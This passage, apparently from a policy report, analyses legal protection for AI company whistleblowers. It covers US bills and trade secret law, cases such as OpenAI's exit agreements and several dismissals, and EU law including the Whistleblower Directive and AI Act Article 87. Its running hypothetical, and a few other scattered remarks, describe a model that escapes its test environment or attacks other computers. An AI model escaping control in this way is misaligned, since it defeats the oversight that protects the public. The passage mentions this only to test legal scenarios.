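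The middle row is the least obvious. *MacLean* decided what "specifically prohibited by law" means, not what "lawful" means. In ordinary English, a person who breaks a binding regulation has not acted lawfully, especially if breaking it is a crime. An insider could therefore win the argument that MacLean won and still lose her case over the word "lawful".

Paragraph (8) has separate rules for disclosures to inspectors general and to Congress. These rules omit the words "specifically prohibited by law", so they might protect some reports that the borrowed exclusion would otherwise leave unprotected. But section 113 requires a "lawful disclosure" as well as a "lawful act", so the separate rules would not protect a report that a leak law had made criminal.

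Even in the worst case, an insider's lawyer could argue that Congress is unlikely to have encouraged people to warn regulators about AI and then made those same warnings a crime, so a court should read the leak law as not covering them. A judge might accept this argument if the leak law were unclear about which recipients it covered, but would probably reject it if the law plainly banned disclosure to anyone without the company's consent. Either way, the insider would have to decide whether to speak before she knew how a court would rule, and she could go to prison if she was wrong.

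S. 1792 is the better text because it has its own danger test and doesn't carry over the exclusion from *MacLean*. But it has the same basic weakness, which could matter even without a future leak law. Trade secret law already lets a company sue over some confidential reports to regulators about dangers that break no law. If our researcher sends a regulator her secret test results, her employer could argue that disclosing them was a civil wrong and so not a "lawful act". A court might reject that argument because the best evidence of danger is usually secret, so accepting it would remove most of the bill's protection for reports of danger.

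She could reduce the risk by telling the regulator only that the model can escape, which is probably not a trade secret, and letting the regulator demand the results from the company. But a leak law that covered all non-public information about what a model can do would make even that one-sentence warning as illegal as sending the full report.

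## What has happened to AI company insiders who spoke up

So far, insiders who have warned about AI have had more to fear from their employers than from prosecutors. Employers have relied on contracts and dismissals. The best-documented contract is one that OpenAI gave to departing employees.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to agree never to criticise the company. Vox, as quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, added that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it.

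The agreement had a confidentiality clause, as most technology companies' contracts do. It also had a non-disparagement clause, which went much further because it covered opinions. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even based on publicly known facts.

People signed to protect their equity. OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity that "vests", meaning that it becomes theirs after they have worked for a certain time. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI therefore didn't need to sue its critics and prove a breach in court, in front of reporters. It could cancel their equity itself and leave them to sue for the money.

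Documents that Vox later published showed that departing employees had 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity, and that in two cases the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI told one employee who asked for two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". When another hired a lawyer and declined to sign, the company told him that he might not be able to take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could normally sell shares only in sales it arranged, so without access to those sales their equity might be worth very little.

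Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo had not leaked anything. The agreement would have punished him for saying that he no longer trusted the company's leaders, an opinion that disclosed no secret.

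The people who leaked the agreements to Vox got results within a week. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised the day after the first article and said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, although his signature was on company documents that allowed something similar. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. The exceptions were those whose agreements had both sides promise not to disparage each other.

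No whistleblower law would clearly have protected Vox's sources, because they went to a journalist. But the wording of the exit contract probably wasn't a trade secret, since a competitor could hardly make money from it. The sources' main risk came from the contract itself.

California law already barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work, but most warnings about AI don't concern unlawful acts. Bullock and Arnold also note that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another AI company could propose an equally broad agreement. They think a court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. The ban on waivers in S. 1792 would remove that uncertainty for the reports the bill protects.

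In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old agreement, each of them could have lost vested equity for signing the brief.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests the company's apology had not reassured them.

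Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no interference with vested equity because of it;
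- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- freedom for current and former staff to raise such concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would allow insiders to give some secrets to the public. The signatories said that insiders should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, insiders should try that first. Until then, the signatories said, insiders should be free to go straight to the public.

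William Saunders, one of the signatories, made the demand easier to accept by distinguishing trade secrets from other confidential information. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that could help another organisation replicate it. Confidential information is a larger category, which also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. Under his definition, a memo in which managers decide to ignore a failed test would be confidential but not a trade secret.

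A company that accepted the fourth principle would in effect authorise some disclosures in advance, so they might no longer count as leaks. Companies have reason to hesitate, because the principle leaves the employee to judge whether the other processes have failed, and a mistaken public disclosure cannot be taken back. OpenAI answered at the time that it already had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns.

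### The complaint under Rule 21F-17

OpenAI's agreements may also have broken a federal rule. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to stop or hinder a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact.

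A company can break the rule through a contract's wording alone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 even though the SEC knew of nobody whom its confidentiality statement had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. These awards can be large because the SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Bullock and Arnold put total awards at more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

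In July 2024 a lawyer for anonymous whistleblowers made a similar allegation against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), he wrote that the company's agreements stopped employees from telling the SEC about violations and made them waive any awards. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that his July 1 letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. Their law firm argued that the agreements might also have violated the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Whistleblower Network News.

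This disclosure was both a leak and whistleblowing, because the whistleblowers took confidential agreements to a regulator without the company's consent. It was also about as safe as such a disclosure can be, because they reported a suspected violation of law to the agency that enforces that law. The letter became public within two weeks, after the Washington Post obtained it from a congressional source, but the whistleblowers' names did not.

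OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators. There is no public sign that the SEC penalised OpenAI.

Even a strict application of Rule 21F-17 would help only some AI insiders. An engineer who tells the SEC that a model is dangerous has not reported a securities violation unless the company has, for example, misled investors about the danger. Reports of securities violations may become more common as AI companies sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential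 ones, in their prospectuses before listing. An employee who knows that a prospectus hides a failed safety test could report that to the SEC. Once the company is public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect her from retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He had worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he described two disclosures that a whistleblower law would treat very differently.

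Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing the company's most important secrets. He gave it to colleagues and, after a serious security incident, to members of the board. He said that OpenAI's human resources department formally warned him for going to the board, and that the company told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. Telling a company's directors about a danger to the company is whistleblowing, and it is hard to see how it could be a leak.

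The second was a document about the preparations that advanced AI would require. Aschenbrenner shared it with three outside researchers for comments. He said that he had removed anything sensitive first and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If the company had not authorised the sharing, this was a leak, though perhaps a trivial one. It was hardly whistleblowing, because he wanted feedback on a draft and was not reporting a danger to people who might stop it.

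OpenAI told the New York Times that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The newspaper reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The breach makes Aschenbrenner's worry look reasonable, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed him.

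He would have had a difficult case under California's general whistleblower law, because weak security at a private company does not necessarily break any law. S. 1792 would clearly protect the memo, as a report of a security lapse, but not the document he gave to outsiders. OpenAI could still say it fired him only for sharing that document, and a court would have to decide whether the memo contributed to the firing.

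The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also depends on whether contact with outsiders was a normal part of their work. An employer that wants to get rid of a troublesome safety researcher can often find a real breach if its confidentiality policy is broad enough, because researchers talk to people outside the company all the time.

### Dismissals after internal objections

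OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had objected to "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual conversations, and had raised concerns about child safety. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the dismissal came after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

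Her reported objections were internal, so the legal question would be whether they were a protected disclosure rather than a leak. California's general whistleblower law would cover them if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break the law, for instance by giving sexual material to children. SB 53 would not have protected her, because the harm she feared was not a catastrophic risk.

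Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either, because the public has only two incompatible statements. If there were a lawsuit, a court could compel OpenAI to produce its internal messages and the details of the discrimination complaint.

In a better-documented dispute, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure dismissed him in September, days after he made his most direct written complaints about safety. He said he had warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the company's humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash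 into a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure had shown investors a safety plan and then weakened it after they invested.

Figure said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. Whether or not they were true, he had a legal advantage over someone who warns that a language model might escape. Ordinary workplace safety law covers a heavy machine that could injure the people working beside it, and misleading investors may be fraud. He could therefore argue that he had reported suspected violations of law, even though no statute specifically covers humanoid robots. He had also told only his superiors, so he had no leak to defend.

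### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

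Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months and gave up equity that would have vested after six. He gave it up voluntarily, so this wasn't retaliation. The loss made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for a company whose shares he owned, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

His warning was very general. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This disclosed no trade secret. It also fell well short of what most whistleblower laws protect, because he reported no violation of law or specific danger, and he spoke to the press rather than a regulator. He had already resigned, so he didn't need protection from dismissal.

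Two people who still worked at Anthropic took a greater risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making such a system reliably do what people want. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. If Anthropic had dismissed them, the whistleblower laws would probably not have helped, because both had spoken publicly.

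There is no report that Anthropic did so, or that it threatened Coxon. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson defended the company's record, said it had always been transparent about "unprecedented risks", and supported a lawful way for the industry to pace its releases together. Anthropic deserves some credit for this restraint, though punishing people for repeating a concern it publicizes itself would have been awkward. It has not yet faced the harder test of an employee publishing an embarrassing internal result.

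David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he probably knew a good deal about what OpenAI had found and what it chose to publish. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he repeated the criticism of OpenAI's culture to NPR.

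Robinson's argument was more specific than Coxon's. He said OpenAI finds problems by releasing its systems and then improves the safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already made public. This let him criticise the company without disclosing a secret incident. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

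His essay would have been far riskier under the old exit agreement, because it was plainly disparaging and he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. But outsiders still can't check most of what he and Coxon said. They can judge his argument about trial and error, but to find out whether OpenAI ignored a particular warning, they would need documents he was not free to publish.

### What company policies promise

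OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. Employees can report a problem in several ways, including through a hotline that accepts anonymous calls. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith and recognises their right to go to government agencies.

In the same month, Anthropic added several promises to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that such an agreement exists. A few months earlier, one of its founders had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety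 concerns.

Google, which owns Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation in its general code of conduct. This gives an AI researcher weaker assurance than a more specific policy would, because a general code doesn't explain what she may do with a secret test result.

Companies have thus largely accepted the first demand of the "Right to Warn" letter, at least in their public statements. The internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide meets part of the second. None of these policies meets the fourth demand, so an employee who publishes confidential evidence after every internal channel has failed can still expect to lose her job.

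A policy is also weaker than a statute because the company writes it, interprets it and can usually change it. Courts sometimes treat a written personnel policy as part of an employment contract, but an employee who relies on that has to sue first. The company can also use the policy against her. When OpenAI accused its three researchers of going outside company procedures, it treated those procedures as the boundary between a proper report and a leak. That is reasonable if the procedures work, but if they don't, a researcher who bypasses them for a good reason can be accused of the same violation as one who was careless.

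### The penalties companies have used

There is no public record of anyone being criminally charged for warning about the safety of an AI system, or of an AI company suing an insider for trade secret theft over such a warning. The criminal trade secret case against Linwei Ding did not concern a warning.

| Insider | Who received the information | Did secrets leave the company? | What the company did |
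|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The public, after he resigned | No | Put his vested equity at risk, then backed down |
| Vox's sources | A journalist | Yes, contract terms | Apologised and changed the agreements |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Board members and three outside researchers | Disputed | Dismissed him |
| Ryan Beiermeister | People inside OpenAI | No | Dismissed her, for a reason it calls unrelated |
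| Robert Gruendel | His superiors at Figure AI | No | Dismissed him, citing performance |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni | Allegedly, an outside safety organisation | Disputed | Dismissed them |
| Jacob Coxon | The public, as he resigned | No sign of it | Defended its record |
| David Robinson | The public, as he resigned | No sign of it | Defended its record |

The people who lost their jobs had mostly spoken inside the company or to a few outsiders, while those who criticised their employers most publicly had already decided to leave. Several of the dismissals may have been justified, and eight cases are too few to prove much, but an employee who looks at them could easily conclude that it is safer to resign and publish an essay than to stay and complain. That would be bad for safety, because the people who can show a manager the evidence would leave.

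Despite the lack of prosecutions, some insiders may have kept quiet because they feared criminal charges. None of the people who spoke up is known to have published test results, training methods or weights, so it is unclear how a prosecutor would respond to such a leak. Companies also have practical reasons to avoid the courts. A lawsuit draws attention to the warning and may force the company to hand over internal documents, and firing someone is quicker.

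A criminal leak law would matter most to people who have already resigned. An employer can no longer fire them, and OpenAI has given up its threat to cancel their vested equity. They can still be sued for disclosing secrets, but the cases of Coxon and Robinson suggest that former employees who stick to opinions and public facts currently have little to fear. A broadly worded leak law could put even them at risk of prosecution.

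## Whistleblower immunity in the European Union

In the European Union, an employer may not dismiss or sue an insider for reporting a breach of AI law through the right channel, and in most cases the state may not prosecute her either. Most of this protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive is an EU law that each of the 27 member states must write into its own legislation. This one sets minimum standards, so a state may give whistleblowers more protection but not less.

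### Who can report, and about what

The Whistleblower Directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of subcontractors. It also covers people who have left the company and applicants who learned of a breach during a job interview. None of them has to be an EU citizen.

Compared with American law, the directive helps outside testers the most. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's report can cancel her contract or cut off the organisation she works for. The directive counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation, and also protects legal entities connected with the whistleblower through her work. The American bill S. 1792 would leave many outside testers unprotected.

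The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or the security of computer networks. The breach may have already happened or be very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach also count. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope, so she keeps her protection if she makes an honest mistake about the facts or the law.

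A whistleblower's motives are irrelevant to her protection, according to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the European Union's directive. An engineer who reports a breach because she is angry about a missed promotion has the same protection as one who is worried about the public. The American trade secret immunity, by contrast, depends on the whistleblower's purpose. Under the directive, a person who knowingly reports false information can still face penalties.

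### Internal, external and public channels

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the whistleblower within three months what it has done or plans to do. Each member state must also designate authorities to receive external reports. These authorities normally have three months to respond, or six if the case justifies it.

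Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but a whistleblower may go straight to an authority. She has the same protection if she reports to an EU body instead of a national one.

Going public is harder. Under Article 15, the directive protects a public disclosure only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- she has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit;
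- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because the company could destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with it.

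Under the recitals, a disclosure to the media, an elected official or a civil society organisation counts as public. An insider who gives secret test results to a member of parliament or an AI safety nonprofit would therefore probably have to meet one of the three conditions, even if the recipient promised to keep the results private.

The second condition suits an AI system that is already attacking other people's computers. It is much less useful to a researcher who thinks the model after her company's next one will be too dangerous to control. She would normally have to report to an authority first and wait three months, which is a long time in AI development.

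### The immunity in Article 21

A whistleblower who meets these conditions has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and does not incur "liability of any kind" for the disclosure. According to the recitals, this means civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability. Article 24 forbids employers to limit these rights by contract, so a confidentiality agreement can't remove the immunity. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have been unenforceable against a former employee in Paris who made a protected disclosure, though it might still have stopped her from merely criticising the company.

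The immunity covers a disclosure only if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal the breach. If a two-page summary proves that the company skipped a required test, she may lose the protection for 300 pages of training code sent with it. She can be mistaken about what was necessary and still be protected, as long as her belief was reasonable at the time.

Article 21 also covers how a whistleblower obtained the information, which the American trade secret immunity leaves mostly to other laws. According to the recitals, she may copy documents that she can lawfully open, or take them out of the building, even if her contract says they belong to the company. She may also be immune if she read a colleague's emails or files she does not normally use, as long as this raises only a civil or employment issue. If she committed a separate crime to get the information,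 such as hacking or physical trespass, a prosecutor can still charge her with it.

If the company sues her for disclosing trade secrets, she can ask the court to dismiss the case. The recitals put the burden on the company to prove that she did not meet the directive's conditions, whereas the Massachusetts court put that burden on Timothy Loftus. In EU retaliation cases, once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had another good reason.

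### Trade secret law and the German example

EU trade secret law contains a second exception, which is older than the Whistleblower Directive and looser in some ways. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Article 5 requires courts to dismiss such a claim if the defendant was exercising their freedom of expression, or was revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest.

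Under Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, a disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is also lawful under trade secret law. A whistleblower who does not meet those conditions can still try to rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive.

| | Whistleblower Directive | Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What she may reveal | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
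| To whom | Her company or an authority; the public under conditions | No fixed list |
| Motive | Irrelevant | She must act to protect the general public interest |
| Liability removed | Civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related | Civil claims for misuse of a trade secret |

"Misconduct" need not be illegal. A manager who hides a failed safety test from the company's board may be guilty of misconduct even if no law required him to report it. However, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Trade Secrets Directive, the exception applies only where directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity comes to light, and where the person had every reason to believe in good faith that she was acting properly. This makes the exception hard to apply to disclosures about a danger that nobody has handled badly.

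The Trade Secrets Directive leaves criminal penalties to national law. Under Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019, an employee who discloses an employer's secret without authority faces up to three years in prison or a fine. A prosecutor must prove that she acted to promote competition, out of self-interest, to benefit a third party or to harm the company. The maximum rises to five years if she knows that somebody will use the secret abroad.

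The German offence includes the words "for the benefit of a third party", so it could cover more whistleblowers than the American offence, which requires an intended economic benefit. But section 5 of the German act exempts a disclosure that reveals illegal acts or "professional or other misconduct" if it is suited to protecting the general public interest. The crime consists of breaking the act's ban on disclosure, so a disclosure that section 5 permits is not a crime. The German government's explanation of the clause gave child labour in countries that allow it as an example of misconduct that is legal.

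Germany's separate Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since July 2023, lets employees disclose trade secrets in a report if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. The act covers all criminal offences, including those unrelated to EU law. German employees can therefore often choose between two exemptions. For reports to an authority, the one in the Whistleblower Protection Act is safer because employees don't have to argue about the public interest.

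### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The Whistleblower Directive did not originally cover the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to the law firm Kinstellar, protection from retaliation for such reports applies only from August 2, 2026. Before then, the directive protected an AI insider only if her report also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

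Just before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation signed on July 8, 2026, but did not change or postpone Article 87. The regulation does affect what an insider can report, because it delays the Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products like medical devices. An engineer who finds today that a hiring system falls short of the future standards can hardly report a breach, since her company still has a year to fix it.

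Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies, could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An insider therefore needs to know when her company released the model, which may be hard to determine if the company has updated it many times.

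The omnibus also made the AI Office a more useful place to report. It gave the office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect such a company's premises in the EU, order it to provide access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. No American agency has comparable powers over these companies.

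### Dangers that break no rule

The Whistleblower Directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach, but it defines a breach more broadly than most American laws do. The definition includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. For example, the AI Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If a company split one training run into two purely to stay below that threshold, an employee could report it even if no rule forbade the split.

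The extra duties are broad. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A company that ignores a serious danger has probably failed to mitigate it, so many dangers that involve no breach of a specific rule in the United States would involve one in the EU.

The unreleased model in our researcher's company is a harder case because Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes "research, testing or development activity" on models before their release. The company would argue that the Act does not yet apply, even though the model has escaped from its test environment. The researcher could reply that her company is using the model for ordinary work as well as testing it, and that Article 55 expressly covers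 risks from a model's development. She could also cite Recital 97, which exempts some models that a company uses only internally but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

No one can be sure whether a court would find that the directive covers the whistleblower's report, but she may not need that ruling. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the directive covers it, and a serious legal dispute on the point suggests that she has them. A short written opinion from a lawyer before she reports would make those grounds much easier to prove.

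Other warnings clearly fall outside the directive because they express disagreement with a company's decision rather than report a breach. An example is a warning from an employee who thinks a model's remaining risk is still far too high, even though the company carried out every required test, adopted sensible safeguards and told the AI Office about that risk before releasing the model.

Some national laws would protect her anyway. France protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest, even if no one has broken a law, as long as they act in good faith and gain no direct financial benefit. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports of a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. These laws matter for AI because the developer Mistral is based in Paris and several American AI companies have offices in Dublin. An employee with the same evidence would have no protection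 in a state that adopted only the minimum standards.

### The AI Office's tool and the code of practice

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel accepts reports from people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

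People without such a connection can use a separate complaints tool, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that those complaints are not anonymous.

Anonymity is valuable because an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify. But if only six people have seen a test report, the employer may be able to work out who sent it. The directive still protects people who reported anonymously if they are later identified.

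AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues that insiders anywhere can use the tool to find out from experts whether their concerns are justified. This is an advantage over reporting to California's attorney general, whose staff are mostly lawyers. The tool also accepts documents from people outside the EU, which is risky for them because EU law can't protect them from their own country's laws.

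The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits companies to a healthy "risk culture". The signs of such a culture listed in the chapter include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

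The wording about systemic risks partly fills the gap in the directive, because a worker can report such a risk without alleging a breach. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. But the promise not to retaliate is weaker than in a March 2025 draft, which made it a separate commitment. The promise also gives her no immunity from prosecution, and it is unclear whether she could enforce it in court. It would be useful mainly as evidence, because the AI Office could consider a dismissal for such a report when judging whether the company was following the code.

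### Classified information, national laws and staff abroad

The immunity does not apply to classified information. Article 3 of the directive leaves national and EU secrecy laws as they are, and member states keep full responsibility for national security. If a company adapts a model for a member state's army and the defence ministry classifies the test results, an employee who reports them has no more protection under the directive than an American contractor has under the Espionage Act. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so there may be no breach to report.

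Member states can make small exceptions. Germany lets employees report a crime that involves documents at its lowest classification level, but only to an internal channel. This is little help if the people who run the channel work under the person responsible for the crime.

National laws also differ because many states adopted the directive late or did no more than it required. The deadline was December 2021, and Germany missed it by a year and a half. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay. States may also decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports.

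Article 87 may cause further delays. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, warns that some states may be slow to implement it. National whistleblower acts often list the laws they cover, and a state may not have added the AI Act to its list. An employee generally can't enforce a directive against a private employer, so she would have to argue that Article 87 itself makes up for the omission, because it is part of a regulation and regulations apply without national legislation. The argument is good, but an employee who has just lost her job may not want to be the first to test it.

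The biggest limit on EU immunity is that most of the people who build the leading models work in the United States. The AI Act applies to an American company that sells its model in Europe, so an engineer in San Francisco may well know about a breach of EU law, and she can report it to the AI Office. But if her employer dismisses her or sues her in California, an American court will apply American law. American trade secret law would give her no immunity for the report, and a prosecutor might accuse her of economic espionage, although the EU may not count as a foreign government. She would be wise to send the AI Office an anonymous warning that contains no trade secrets and let the office demand the documents from the company.

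### LuxLeaks and *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Insiders who don't meet the directive's conditions can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including every EU state and Britain. It works like a public-interest defence that a court hears after the state or an employer has punished the person. The European Court of Human Rights set out six criteria for such claims in 2008, in the case of Iacob Guja, a Moldovan official who lost his job after giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference with prosecutors. The court later refined the criteria in a case arising from the LuxLeaks disclosures.

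Antoine Deltour, an auditor at the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, copied thousands of pages of confidential tax agreements just before he left the firm in 2010. In these agreements, Luxembourg's tax authorities had approved arrangements that let multinational companies pay very little tax. Deltour gave the documents to the French journalist Edouard Perrin, who used them in a television programme in 2012. Raphaël Halet, another PwC employee, then contacted Perrin and gave him 16 documents, mostly tax returns of well-known companies. In 2014 an international group of journalists published the agreements, and the scandal led to changes in EU tax rules.

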